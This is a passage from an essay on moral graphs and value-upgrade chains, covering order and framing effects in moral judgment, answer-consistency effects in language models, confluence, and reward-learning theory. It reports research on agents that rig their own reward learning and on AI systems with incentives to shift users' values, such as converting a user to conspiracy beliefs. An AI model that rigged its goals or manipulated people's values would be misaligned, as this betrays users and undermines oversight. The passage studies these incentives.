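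Because order shifts the ratings of one scenario more than the other, it also changes how people compare them. When Switch came first, 24% of participants gave Push and Switch the same rating, and when it came second, 45% did. For Drop and Switch, the figures were 46% and 70%. The change for Drop and Switch would matter more in a moral graph because it crosses 50%. If an arrow required a majority to see a difference between the two, it would exist only when Switch came first.

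Half of the participants were told to reflect before answering. They had to wait at least 15 seconds, think of arguments against their first reaction, and consider how they would respond to other versions of the case. They took about twice as long as the other participants and gave the two scenarios the same rating less often (39% of the time, compared with 54%). But the order effect was no smaller for them than for the others.

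Expertise didn't help either. Philosophers who knew the trolley problem well, who claimed expertise on it, or who said they had a stable opinion before the study were just as susceptible to order effects as the rest. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, the share who rated the two scenarios the same rose from 26% to 56% when Switch came second. For the other philosophers, it rose only from 42% to 52%. These results make it hard to believe that expertise removes the order effect. They don't show that expertise makes it worse, because there were only 99 specialists and the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

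### How much the order effects matter

Order can shift moral judgments only within limits. The rating of Push moved by only 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, and people condemned it in either order. Perhaps order mainly affects judgments that people don't hold firmly. If so, changing the order could overturn doubtful upgrades but not clear ones.

The evidence on general principles partly supports this. The Doctrine of the Double Effect holds, roughly, that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a side effect. In 2012, 62% of the philosophers endorsed it after one order and 46% after the other. In 2015, the figures were 59% and 62%, a difference that could easily be chance. Schwitzgebel and Cushman say they didn't replicate the earlier finding, though only 66 of the philosophers took part under conditions close to the original ones, too few for a direct comparison.

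However, a wiser-than judgment is more like a verdict on a case than an endorsement of a principle. It compares one pair of values in one context, and most judges won't have thought about that pair before. The steps in a good chain are also small, which likely makes them harder to judge than pushing someone off a footbridge.

Earlier questions also affected which principles people endorsed. In 2015, participants who had seen Drop answered differently from those who had seen Push, whatever the order of the scenarios. Among non-philosophers, 60% endorsed the Doctrine of the Double Effect after Push and 50% after Drop. The doctrine treats the two scenarios alike, since both use a person's death as a means. They differ in physical contact, and people seem to have endorsed the doctrine to justify a reaction that it doesn't explain. Philosophers showed a smaller difference in the same direction,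 63% against 57%, which may have been due to chance.

Random assignment can stop order effects from favouring one value, since the order will sway some judges one way and some the other. This wouldn't have worked reliably in the American trial, because people with similar values would often have read similar stories. If reading about religious guidance changes how someone judges the next story, it would have shifted the judgments of like-minded raters in the same direction, and adding more of those raters wouldn't cancel the shift.

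A judge's earlier answers could also hide a cycle. Suppose she accepts the moves from Candour to Tact and from Tact to Comfort, and a minute later considers the move from Comfort back to Candour. She may refuse it only because she remembers her first two answers and wants to seem consistent. If she had seen the same three pairs in another order, she might have refused a different one. A test that presents all three pairs in one sitting may therefore miss some cycles.

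### Language models and their own answers

Within a conversation, a language model processes everything that came before, including its own replies. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) measured how one answer affects the next in 22 open-weight models from four families, with up to 73 billion parameters. He wrote six yes-or-no questions about each of 120 subjects, such as whether chess is a sport and whether chess is mainly a hobby. He then inserted either "Yes" or "No" as the model's answer to one question and asked it another about the same subject, for a total of 3,600 question pairs.

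If $\ell$ stands for the log-odds that the model answers yes to the second question, the effect of the first answer is

$$\kappa = \ell(\text{after Yes}) - \ell(\text{after No}).$$

A positive $\kappa$ means that the second answer moves towards the first. The two conversations differ in only one word, so only that word can explain the difference.

In the median model, changing the first answer changed the probability of a yes to the second by 9 percentage points on average. The average change was between 6 and 22 points in every model except the smallest Qwen3 model, where it was 71. These averages probably understate the effect on questions whose answers are less certain, because they include many near-certain answers, which have little room to change. When Armstrong asked the second question alone, models trained to follow instructions gave one answer a probability of at least 99% in about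 two thirds of the pairs.

In 15 of the 19 instruction-trained models, a yes to the first question made a yes to the second less likely on more than half of the pairs. Some of this may be sensible, since someone who considers chess a sport has a reason to deny that it is mainly a hobby. But that can't explain all of it, because one version of Qwen3, given the same questions, moved towards its first answer on 12% of pairs when told to answer as a member of the public taking a survey and on 81% when told to be a helpful assistant.

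If value comparisons work the same way, a model that has accepted the move from Candour to Tact might become more or less willing to accept the next move, depending on a line of instructions unrelated to either value. Its chains would then tend to run longer under one set of instructions than under the other.

Nobody has shown that they work in the same way. Armstrong inserted the first answers instead of letting the models produce them, and answering short survey questions is very different from deciding which of two values is wiser. His models are also small by current standards. Still, the effect appeared in every model he tried and seems fairly general within each one. He found a single pattern of internal activity, shared across topics as different as foods and social groups, and suppressing it left at most 17% of the effect.

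Suppression isn't a safe fix, because it also changed some models' answers to questions asked alone. Starting a new conversation for each pair of values is much simpler and completely removes the influence of earlier answers, though not the influence of position. Human judges can't start afresh, so researchers can at best vary the order and measure the effect.

### A story that runs one way

Any question put to a judge is subject to the effects of position and earlier questions. The direction of a transition story has a different kind of effect, because the judge reads an argument for replacing discipline with curiosity and no argument for the reverse.

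GPT-4's notes for that story show how little the direction can depend on the reasons. GPT-4 wrote that curiosity can drive personal growth and achievement more powerfully than discipline alone. Plenty of parents would also agree with the reverse, that discipline can drive growth and achievement more powerfully than curiosity alone, so the reason supports whichever value the writer puts first.

Some stories are harder to reverse. Suppose a judge moves from Candour to Tact because Tact keeps the truth and adds attention to the friend's feelings. Anyone telling the story in reverse has to explain why she stopped caring about those feelings. Charles Taylor counted a move as a gain in understanding when people could convincingly describe it in one direction but not the other. One could apply this standard by asking GPT-4 to write the reversed story. If that story is equally convincing, the original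 hasn't shown a gain in Taylor's sense.

Nobody has measured how far these stories sway people, but the 2015 study of philosophers gives some idea of how much wording alone can affect choices. Besides the boxcar scenarios, participants considered a disaster that would kill several hundred people, and chose between a programme certain to save some of them and a gamble that might save everyone or no one. One version described how many people would "be saved" and the other how many would "die", with equivalent numbers. Among philosophers, 32% chose the gamble in the "saved" version and 79% in the "die" version. Among other academics, 43% and 83% did.

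A change of wording in the disaster scenario can move trained philosophers by 47 percentage points. That result doesn't measure the effect of stories, which could be weaker. The two versions of the disaster describe identical options, so participants have only the wording to sway them, while a parent who compares discipline with curiosity can draw on years of experience. But a transition story also changes much more than a verb. It adds a sympathetic narrator, a problem with the old value and a happy result from the new one. It would therefore be rash to assume that a whole story moves ordinary readers by only a few points.

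Some of the shift may be reasonable. Schwitzgebel and Cushman discuss Mandel's suggestion that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the certain option more attractive in that version. They reply that, if so, the same reading should apply whenever people see those words, but participants who had just answered a similar problem with the opposite wording gave answers closer to an even split. This suggests that hearing the other side first weakens the effect of a one-sided description, which is mildly encouraging for anyone designing a moral graph.

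Klingefjord and colleagues suggest that real accounts from users' conversations might eventually replace the generated stories. If people reported moves in both directions, a researcher could compare how many parents had gone from discipline to curiosity with how many had gone the other way. But people seldom describe a change in their values as a loss of wisdom, so the accounts would be biased too, with nearly every one presenting its own direction as progress, as GPT-4's stories do.

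### What the later endorsement shows

89% of participants called their value's position in the finished graph fair, which seems to answer these worries. Klingefjord and colleagues draw the ambitious conclusion from this figure that a weaker judge can evaluate the moral reasoning of a stronger one. Their hope that people could check a superintelligent AI's upgrades is based partly on it.

But the participants approved the result after seeing it, and nobody showed them a different one for comparison. A method from research on choice blindness would help here. Psychologists secretly alter people's answers on a questionnaire, hand it back and ask them to explain the altered answers. Some people don't notice the change and defend a view they never chose. If something similar happens with moral graphs, people might find reasons to approve of whatever position they are shown.

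A control group would show how strongly the 89% supports the claim that people recognise a sound ranking. The researchers could show half of the participants the true arrangement and the other half a false one, with the wiser and less wise neighbours exchanged, and tell everyone the truth afterwards. If 85% of the second group also called their position fair, only 4 of the 89 percentage points would depend on what the graph showed. If only 30% did, the 89% would be strong evidence for the claim.

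There is some reason to expect participants to notice. The woman with the "Religious Adherence" card first approved of it, but refused it after learning that the chatbot would support other users in other faiths. She gave in only when the chatbot limited the question to her own use, so she was clearly not accepting whatever appeared on the screen. But that card was her own and concerned something central to her life. The fairness question concerned two values that came from strangers, and people may be much less careful about those.

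Another problem is that the word "fair" makes the question measure acceptance of the outcome. A voter can think an election was fair and still think the winner was a poor choice. Similarly, someone who trusts the procedure might say that their value's position is fair while still believing that their value is the wiser one. Acceptance matters for a public process, but it is a poor substitute for an independent judgment that the upgrade is real.

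### Telling the story both ways

The most useful missing experiment would test each pair of values in both directions, and it would be cheap to run. GPT-4 would write the stories for both directions with the same prompts and at the same length. It would write several per direction so that one unusually moving story couldn't decide the result. Each judge would read a story in one direction, chosen at random, and answer the usual question about whether the narrator became wiser. A third group would see only the two cards, in random order, and say which value is wiser, if either. Their answers would show how card order affects the judgment and what people think without a story.

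For Candour and Tact, the results might look like any of these:

| Accept the story from Candour to Tact | Accept the story from Tact to Candour | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | Judges see a gain in one direction and resist a story that runs against it. |
| 80% | 75% | Either story persuades, so GPT-4's choice of direction decides where the arrow points. |
| 30% | 25% | Judges see no upgrade, only a shift in focus. |
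| 35% | 80% | GPT-4 had the direction backwards. |

The trial produced only the first column, in which the top two rows are identical. To separate them, let $f$ be the share of judges who accept the forward story and $r$ the share who accept the reversed one. Then $(f+r)/2$ measures how readily judges accept stories about this pair in either direction, and $(f-r)/2$ measures how much the direction matters. In the top row, average acceptance is 50%, and direction shifts it by 30 points either way. In the second row, the average is 77.5%, and direction shifts it by only 2.5 points. The majority rule would therefore give the second pair an arrow each way, which is already a cycle.

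Judges could accept both stories at high rates without being gullible, because they may be right about both narrators. A strict parent may grow wiser by learning to encourage curiosity, and a scatterbrained one by learning some discipline. The answers would then show what each narrator lacked, not that either value makes the other unnecessary. The researchers could check this by adding a question closer to their definition, such as whether the narrator will ever again need to choose by the old value in this kind of situation.

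Testing pairs individually would require more votes per pair than the trial collected. About 80 judges per direction would be needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% acceptance in one direction and 60% in the other, at the 5% significance level. Five hundred people reading three stories each would therefore be enough to test only nine pairs. If the same 500 people were spread over all 100 arrows, they would give about 750 votes in each direction. The smallest average difference they could detect would be about seven points, or slightly larger because each person votes three times. A second trial no larger than the first could therefore show whether the direction of the story matters across the graph as a whole, but not which individual arrows to trust.

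## Different endpoints without any cycle

The order of offers can decide where a chain ends even if the judge is consistent, no story misleads her and the graph has no cycle. The parenting values from the American trial come close to a real example. Participants ranked curiosity above discipline but didn't rank curiosity against a healthy family environment. Klingefjord and colleagues report no arrow from discipline to a healthy family environment. Suppose participants would also have accepted that move, because a strict parent might decide that the rules were only there to help everyone get along. Discipline would then have two upgrades and, if no other value improves on either, two possible endpoints.

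A parent who lives by discipline would end at whichever of the two values she read about first. This affects the advice an AI system would give about the boy who spends all his time at his computer. If it followed curiosity, it might ask what he does there and build on that, while if it followed the other value, it might ask how he and his parents have been getting on.

Both answers could be good, since the two values may be on a par. But the parent's own judgments don't determine which answer is reached, so something else must. Whether having several endpoints is a defect is a separate question.

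If the graph contains both arrows, the fork is visible. But people can vote on a move only after GPT-4 has written a story for it. If it had never written the story from discipline to a healthy family environment, the graph would show one endpoint for discipline and nobody would suspect a second. Even when the fork is visible, the values are still ranked with PageRank, which in its standard form splits a value's support equally between the values it points to. Discipline would give half its support to each endpoint, and the one with more support from elsewhere in the graph would win.

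### Choosing in stages

The economist Charles Plott introduced a test for this kind of problem in 1973 and, as *A short way to stability* (2025) notes, called it path independence. Let $C(S)$ be the values that a judge keeps when she considers the set $S$. In the form that *Choice and Market Design* (2021) uses, the condition is

$$C(S\cup T)=C(C(S)\cup C(T)).$$

A judge must keep the same values whether she considers them all at once or splits them into two groups, chooses from each, and then chooses again from those she kept.

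The cycle from Candour to Tact to Comfort and back fails this test. Suppose a judge compares two of the three values, keeps the wiser one, and compares it with the value she left out:

| First comparison | Winner | Second comparison | Final winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candour and Tact | Tact | Tact and Comfort | Comfort |
| Tact and Comfort | Comfort | Comfort and Candour | Candour |
| Comfort and Candour | Candour | Candour and Tact | Tact |

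Her verdicts are the same in every row, but the value she leaves out of the first comparison always wins. Plott's condition would require her choice from all three values to equal every entry in the last column, which is impossible because the entries differ.

Removing the cycle doesn't guarantee a single endpoint if the judge has to keep exactly one value. According to *Mathematics of Plott choice functions*, a rule that always picks a single winner is path independent only if it picks the top of one complete ranking. The parent has no complete ranking, because she doesn't rank curiosity against a healthy family environment. If she can keep both, she discards only discipline, however she groups the three values.

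A judge can keep every value that no other value beats, and this works if "wiser than" is transitive. If it isn't, the result can depend on the order in which she considers the values. Suppose that Tact is wiser than Candour and Comfort is wiser than Tact, while Comfort and Candour are on a par. A judge who considers all three together keeps only Comfort. A judge who starts with Tact and Comfort discards Tact, and when she then considers Candour, nothing left beats it, so she keeps both Comfort and Candour.

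*Stable and metastable contract networks* (2022) breaks Plott's condition into two simpler ones. This example violates the condition that removing rejected options from the menu shouldn't change the choice. Tact wasn't chosen, but its presence on the menu was the only reason to reject Candour. A person moving along a chain keeps removing values from the menu, because she stops comparing new offers with the values she has left behind.

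The same work reports a result by Aizerman and Malishevski that a single judge's rule behaves like a panel of consistent rankings, each contributing its top value, if the rule satisfies Plott's condition and always keeps something. The parent who keeps two values behaves like a panel of two parents who disagree about which is better. Priya, Sam and Lena each had a different favourite, so such a rule would keep all three. Order would never matter, but they'd be no closer to a decision until someone suggested a value they all ranked first.

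### When every fork rejoins

Plott's condition is about choosing from a menu, while someone on a chain responds to one offer at a time. Computer scientists have a better tool for this in the theory of rewriting, which describes how a program simplifies an expression step by step. Given (2 + 3) × (4 + 1), the program can add up either bracket first and will get 25 both ways. We can treat a moral graph the same way, with values as the expressions and accepted upgrades as the steps. An endpoint corresponds to an expression that no rule can simplify further.

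A rewriting system is confluent if any two chains from the same start can continue until they meet. Checking this directly would mean comparing every pair of chains, however long. In 1942 the mathematician Max Newman proved a lemma that allows a much smaller check. As *Partial monoids* (2010) states it, a system in which every chain ends is confluent if and only if it is locally confluent. A system is locally confluent if every fork, where one value has two accepted upgrades, rejoins, meaning that both upgrades can lead to a common value in any number of steps. So if every chain ends and every fork rejoins, each start has exactly one endpoint.

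To prove this, suppose that every chain ends and every fork rejoins, but some value has two endpoints. Because every chain ends, we can pick a value with two endpoints whose upgrades have only one each. Take a chain from it to each endpoint. If both chains begin with the same upgrade, that upgrade has two endpoints, which contradicts our choice. If they begin with different upgrades, those upgrades rejoin at some value, and any endpoint of that value is also an endpoint of both upgrades. Since each upgrade has only one endpoint, both chains end there, which contradicts their having different endpoints.

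Here is an invented example with five parenting values. Maya and Tom agree about everything except one move:

| Current value | Upgrades Maya accepts | Upgrades Tom accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Discipline | Curiosity, Family | Curiosity, Family |
| Curiosity | Learning Together | Learning Together |
| Family | Patience | Patience |
| Patience | Learning Together | none |
| Learning Together | none | none |

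Maya's only fork is at Discipline, which leads to either Curiosity or Family. Curiosity leads to Learning Together in one step and Family leads there in two, so the branches rejoin. None of her chains has more than three steps. She therefore passes the test, and she ends at Learning Together wherever she starts.

Tom thinks the move from Patience to Learning Together is a shift in focus, so he refuses it. The two paths from Discipline therefore no longer meet, and he ends at either Learning Together or Patience, depending on whether he hears about Curiosity or Family first. Neither offer seems important at the time. The endpoints differ because he refuses to move on from Patience, which he reaches only after two steps.

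The requirement that every chain ends is easy to overlook. Suppose a judge finds the story from discipline to curiosity convincing, and the reversed story too. She would also accept a move from discipline to Responsibility and one from curiosity to Creativity, but no move away from Responsibility or Creativity. The fork at discipline leads to curiosity and Responsibility, and it rejoins because she can go from curiosity back to discipline and on to Responsibility. The fork at curiosity rejoins at Creativity in the same way. Every fork rejoins, yet a chain can end at either Responsibility or Creativity. Researchers who check only the forks would miss this, so they need to remove any cycles first.

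Not every loop causes this problem. *A Formalization of Abstract Rewriting in Agda* (2026) proves a version of the lemma that replaces the requirement that every chain ends with a weaker condition. Its example system is confluent even though two of its terms keep turning into each other.

A judge who sometimes accepts a move and sometimes refuses it needs another version. *Confluence in Probabilistic Rewriting* (2017) provides one for systems with random steps, but it redefines what it means for chains to end, because the usual definition never holds in those systems. Checking one set of answers from an uncertain judge therefore shows only whether those answers are confluent.

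Klingefjord and colleagues report how many cycles their graph has, but not how many of its forks rejoin. If the trial's arrows fell at random among its values, they would create about 58 forks, or fewer if we count only arrows that share a context. A computer could check these instantly, but the result would be hard to interpret because the graph has no verdict on most pairs. A fork may fail to rejoin because people like Tom refused a move, or because nobody asked them about it.

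Passing the test wouldn't make the endpoint wise, either. If every chain ended at Comfort, the graph would be confluent, but the friend with the bad novel would never be told that it's bad.

### When the judge changes along the way

Both tests assume that the verdicts stay the same while the chain goes on. This is an odd assumption about values, because someone who adopts a new value starts to notice different things, which presumably affects how she judges the next offer.

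Suppose that a judge lives by Candour and has just made a friend cry. She thinks almost anything gentler would be an improvement. Tact seems wisest to her because it adds kindness to the truth, but she would take Comfort over what she has now. Her ranking will depend on which value she adopts:

| Value she lives by | Her ranking, wisest first |
|---|---|
| Candour | Tact, Comfort, Candour |
| Tact | Tact, Candour, Comfort |
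| Comfort | Comfort, Tact, Candour |

If someone offers her Tact first, she accepts it and keeps it. If someone offers her Comfort first, she accepts that, and from then on she considers only whether her friend feels supported. When she is later offered Tact, it looks to her like a way of upsetting people with things they don't need to hear, so she refuses it.

If she had kept her original ranking, she would have moved on from Comfort to Tact, and both orders would have ended at Tact. But adopting Comfort removed her reason to move on, so she ended at Comfort, which she would have ranked second at the start.

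This is more troubling than the parent's choice between two values she doesn't rank. Each of the judge's three rankings is complete and transitive, so the judge would pass any test for cycles both before she started and at the end. Asking her whether she is happy with the result wouldn't help, because she would say yes at either endpoint.

One reply is that she should never have accepted Comfort, because it leaves out the truth and so fails the strict reading of "wiser". If she applied that reading at every step, she couldn't lose a concern she still needed. But the move from discipline to curiosity suggests that people don't judge that strictly.

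It would also be a mistake to prevent the judge from changing, because the same mechanism that traps the judge at Comfort can let a parent recognise an improvement she couldn't have appreciated at the start. For example, a parent who has only ever relied on discipline may not see the point of Learning Together until she has spent a few months encouraging her child's curiosity.

If verdicts depend only on the value the judge currently lives by, Newman's lemma still applies, as long as each arrow in the graph records what people who live by its starting value would accept. For the judge above, this gives one arrow from Candour to Tact and another from Candour to Comfort. Neither Tact nor Comfort has an outgoing arrow, so the graph shows that the two paths never rejoin.

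The trial's graph is different, because its voters didn't have to live by the value at the start of an arrow. Klingefjord and colleagues count this as a strength, writing that participants can evaluate moral reasoning "without having lived through it themselves". Participants may be able to do this, but if people who still live by Candour drew an arrow from Comfort to Tact, the graph would look confluent even though nobody who had adopted Comfort would follow that arrow.

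A person may also keep traces of her earlier values. Someone who reaches Comfort through Tact might still care a little about the truth. We would then have to treat each history as a separate node, and five values allow 325 histories even if nobody ever returns to a value.

### Learning that the learner can influence

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) proves results about a similar problem, in which an agent's actions affect the goals it learns. A reward function is a rule that gives each course of events a score. The agent learns its reward function from people while already trying to score well on it. If some reward functions are easier to satisfy than others, the agent has an incentive to learn an easy one.

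Their main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and who treats the answer as final. Success as a banker scores 10 and success as a doctor scores 1. How far the child can influence the lesson depends on what the parents would say:

| What the child expects | Effect of choosing which parent to ask | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, on either career with equal probability | None | Uninfluenceable |
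| Each parent is equally likely to name either career, regardless of the other | May change the answer but not the odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Decides the answer | Riggable |

Learning is uninfluenceable if it only reveals what facts about the world have already settled. It is riggable if the agent's choices change the reward function the agent ends up with on average.

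Maya is like the child whose parents agree, since no order of offers can change her endpoint. The judge who starts at Candour is like the child whose parents disagree, at least if whoever makes the offers knows her rankings. The comparison isn't exact, because the child chooses which parent to ask in order to get an easier career, while the judge might meet Comfort first by accident.

Uninfluenceable learning is always unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse: for every unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function, if the set of possible worlds is large enough. They also prove that an agent that does as well as possible under an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty, that is, it never chooses a course of action that is sure to turn out worse than some alternative by every reward function it might learn.

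Riggable learning lacks this protection. Suppose the mother will say banker, the father will say doctor, and asking the mother loses the child one point whichever career follows. The child still asks her, because becoming a banker then scores 9 points, while becoming a doctor scores only 1. Yet under either reward function alone, asking the father would have scored one point more. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions would make the best-scoring agent behave like this. A riggable process that looks harmless may therefore become harmful with different rewards.

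Being unriggable isn't sufficient for good learning. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent normally wants its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap its goal so that it wants the other side to win. Whether or not it swaps, it has an even chance of ending up wanting white to win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will swap, because losing at chess is much easier than winning. Similarly, tossing a coin to decide whether the judge at Candour hears about Tact or Comfort first would give both endpoints an even chance, but the result would still depend just as much on the order.

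Armstrong and colleagues also trained simple agents to move around a small grid containing both parents, some money and a stethoscope. They treated the mother's answer as the correct one. When the mother was certain to say banker and the father doctor, the riggable agent went to ask the mother before collecting the money, although this took time and taught it nothing. When both parents were certain to say doctor, it avoided them and went straight to the money. Because it never asked, its learning process stayed undecided between the two careers, and it scored 4.9 by its own measure but −0.1 by the correct reward function.

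Armstrong and colleagues propose tying the agent's goal to something its actions can't affect. An agent told to pursue whatever goal someone writes in a note an hour from now can write the note itself. If it is told to pursue the goal that person would have written had nobody switched the agent on, forging a note achieves nothing. A chain of values could similarly aim for the value the judge would have reached without any offers from the system. This removes the system's influence, but it also rules out the upgrades that Klingefjord and colleagues hope a very capable AI could propose. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process that people can modify while it runs will "almost certainly be riggable".

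### No fixed standard

Treating the mother's answer as correct gives the experiments a standard for measuring mistakes, but people who change their values may not have one. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) extend the earlier work to this case in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, a person's reward function depends on a mental state that includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and an AI system's actions can change that state.

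In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. Bob now wants the system never to do this, but as a believer he would want it always to do so. If the system tries to satisfy whatever Bob wants at each moment, it receives a penalty of 100 for the first exposure and a reward of 100 for every later one, so converting him yields a net gain from the third step onwards.

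Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best by all the reward functions that the person could come to have. Bob's case is ambiguous, and so is the judge's if we treat her rankings as reward functions, because she would defend Tact from one endpoint and Comfort from the other. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematics fits both Bob's story, in which the sceptical Bob seems obviously right, and other stories in which the influence seems welcome. The structure alone therefore can't show whether a person has been deceived or has matured.

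They prove that the incentive to influence people is fairly general. Their theorem covers cases with two reward functions and a one-way switch between them. If the person's long-run average satisfaction after the switch can exceed the best average available without it, a system that maximises satisfaction at each moment will make the switch, provided that it plans far enough ahead. Shorter planning doesn't reliably prevent this, because some influence is rewarded immediately. Clickbait, for example, attracts attention right away, even though it reduces trust later.

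Always judging by the person's original values doesn't work either. If Bob is already a believer when the system learns what he wants, it will keep him one, and will convert him again if he ever has doubts. In an example adapted from Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that judged by his first ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there. The judge's original ranking gives a sensible answer only because, in that example, it happens to put Tact first.

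Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for such a system, including satisfying the person's final values and satisfying the values they would have developed without the system. They object that the second of these, which resembles the envelope remedy, doesn't help people improve more than they would have on their own, and can still push Derek into poetry. Each of the eight either permits influence that seems wrong or is too cautious to be very useful.

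The cautious option they propose allows a policy only if every reward function the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. This works surprisingly well when applied loosely to the judge at Candour, where doing nothing means leaving her as she is. The system may offer Tact, because all three of her rankings put Tact above Candour. It may not offer Comfort, because her ranking at Tact puts Comfort below Candour.

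But this would no longer hold if living by Comfort led her to think that tactful criticism hurts even more than blunt criticism. She would then rank Tact below Candour, and the system could offer nothing. In Bob's case, doing nothing is already the only policy that passes. Under this test, any possible self can veto a policy, including selves that nobody would want to become.

In this model, a reward function scores events and can't directly score a change from one reward function to another. Carroll and colleagues list this as a limitation, and suggest that allowing such scores might help to capture which kinds of influence are legitimate. A wiser-than judgment does score such a change, so a moral graph contains information that their model leaves out. The graph would be even more informative if each vote were recorded with the value that the voter lived by. People might approve of a move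 from Candour to Comfort both before and after making it, while people who live by Tact reject it. That move is very different from one that all of them accept.

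## Whether reflection has a single endpoint

The judge who starts at Candour can end at Tact or at Comfort, and she will defend whichever she reaches. This is a difficulty for theories on which a person's good is whatever she would want after ideal reflection. If that reflection can end in either place, anyone who holds such a theory needs a reason to prefer one endpoint, or has to give up the idea of a single answer.

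The philosopher Peter Railton gave one of the best-known versions in the 1980s. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels wretched and longs for a glass of milk because it reminds him of home. But he is dehydrated, and milk will make him feel worse. Railton imagines a second Lonnie who knows all the relevant facts and reasons flawlessly. This second Lonnie would want the first to want clear fluids, so on Railton's account clear fluids are good for Lonnie. Philosophers call the second Lonnie an ideal advisor.

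Railton's theory requires each person's reflection to settle on one answer. Michael Smith makes a more ambitious claim in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He thinks our reasons for acting depend on what we would want if we were fully rational, and that all fully rational people would converge on the same answer for the same circumstances. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, take him to hold that moral realism, the view that there are moral facts, is true only if rational inquirers converge on a common moral view.

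How serious a problem it is for reflection to have several endpoints depends on what reflection is for. If there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks, reflection is a way to discover them. When two endpoints conflict, at least one is wrong, but there is still a right answer. On the ideal-advisor view, something is good for a person because her ideal advisor wants it for her, so there is no further fact that an endpoint could get wrong. If two conflicting endpoints both count as ideal, there is no single answer to what is good for her.

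### The order of experiences

One medical fact is enough to determine what Lonnie should drink. Comparing whole lives is harder, because an advisor has to know what each life is like for the person living it.

In 1994, David Sobel pointed out that if the advisor tries the lives one after another, she lives the second while remembering the first, which changes what the second is like. One of his examples is an Amish life, which is different for someone who knows what the outside world offers than for someone who has never considered leaving. If the advisor tries the Amish life late in the sequence, she doesn't learn what it is like for most people who live it, but trying it early affects how she judges the lives that follow.

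The advisor could instead forget each life before starting the next, and get all her memories back at the end. Her memories of earlier lives then wouldn't affect how she experiences later ones. But she would still have to make sense of thousands of lives at once, and it isn't obvious why someone in that condition should be a good judge.

Connie Rosati raised a related objection in 1995. A person needs a certain temperament to appreciate a given life, and her experiences change her temperament. Her verdict on a life therefore depends on how earlier experiences have changed her by the time she tries it. The judge who reaches Comfort before she hears about Tact is a small example of this.

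A defender of ideal advisors could let the advisor review the lives repeatedly until her verdict stops changing. She would then no longer be judging on first impressions. But more than one verdict can be stable, so the life she settles on might still depend on how her first round went.

### Choosing an ideal self

The philosopher Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, develops a broader objection, in which the order of experiences is only one of several things that can vary. His target is the view that something is valuable for a person because she would favour it after some procedure that idealises her. The argument runs roughly as follows:

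1. People's attitudes are a tangle, so we can't simply read their values off them.
2. The procedure therefore has to produce a person's values, and there is no independent truth against which to check the result.
3. Not every procedure will do, since brainwashing or a blow to the head could turn someone into a devoted eater of bricks.
4. We therefore need grounds for choosing a procedure. They could come from facts that don't depend on her attitudes, from her actual attitudes or from her idealised attitudes.
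5. None of these picks out one procedure.
6. So unless the acceptable procedures happen to converge, no single ideal self has authority over her.

The first premise distinguishes people from an imaginary robot with "maximise paperclips" written into its program. We could make the robot cleverer and better informed without changing that line, and we would know that its values were the same. People have no such line for us to check, so we can't use one to tell whether a procedure has improved someone or replaced her with someone else.

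The argument depends mostly on the fifth premise. The obvious procedure that doesn't depend on her attitudes is to give her full information, which would prevent mistakes like Lonnie's. But the order in which she takes it in may affect the values she ends up with. Carlsmith compares this to how people acquire values in ordinary life. Someone meets Suzy, who loves the Stoics and is about to start a medical residency, and soon he has moved to Delaware with her and is reading Seneca. Information also doesn't resolve a conflict between honesty and kindness. We could require the ideal self to be calm or empathetic as well, but those are values too, and we would have to defend them.

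Letting a person choose her own reflection procedure has two problems. She may be as torn about procedures as she is about other questions, so her choice might depend on trivial circumstances. Her preferences about procedures would also become immune to criticism, although people do turn against a way of thinking when they see where it leads.

The remaining option is to use the procedure she would choose after ideal reflection. This is circular, because we don't yet know which reflection is ideal. We could at least require that she endorse the procedure after going through it, but Carlsmith thinks this test is too easy to pass. Someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips might well endorse the brainwashing afterward.

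He also imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would make her one too. Full information seems to require that her ideal self has read it. She would call the effect brainwashing before reading the novel and insight afterwards, so asking her at either time can't settle which it is.

A person could avoid choosing a whole procedure in advance by approving each small change before making it, and letting the slightly wiser person she becomes approve the next one. A chain of value upgrades works this way. But approval at every step doesn't fix the endpoint either, since the judge at Candour approved the move to Comfort before she made it.

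The argument is a convincing objection to the view that a single ideal self is guaranteed. But the exception in its last step could be large. Carlsmith accepts that different procedures might lead to much the same place, and thinks that even without full convergence, few of his possible selves would want to eat as many bricks as possible. How far reflection converges is partly an empirical question. Nobody can run ideal reflection on a real person, but researchers have simulated a much simpler kind.

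### Simulated reflection

John Rawls introduced the term "reflective equilibrium" for a state in which a person's judgments about particular cases fit her general principles. She reaches it by repeatedly adjusting each to fit the other.

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned this process into a computer model. It has a small pool of sentences, some of which imply or rule out others. A simulated person accepts some of the sentences, which are her commitments $C$, and adopts a theory $T$, which is a consistent set of principles from the same pool. The model gives every combination a score,

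$$Z=\alpha_A\,\text{account}+\alpha_S\,\text{systematicity}+\alpha_F\,\text{faithfulness}.$$

Account measures how closely the theory's implications match her commitments. Systematicity is higher when a few principles imply a lot. Faithfulness is higher when she has kept more of her initial commitments. The weights on these three measures add up to 1.

The agent picks the theory that scores best with her current commitments, then the commitments that score best with that theory, and repeats this until neither changes. If two options tie, the program picks one at random.

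One of their examples has seven sentences, which have no content in the model. We can fill them in with the friend's bad novel. Two of them are possible principles, "truth comes first" and "support comes first". The other five are judgments that a judge accepts at the start:

| Initial judgment | If truth comes first | If support comes first |
|---|---|---|
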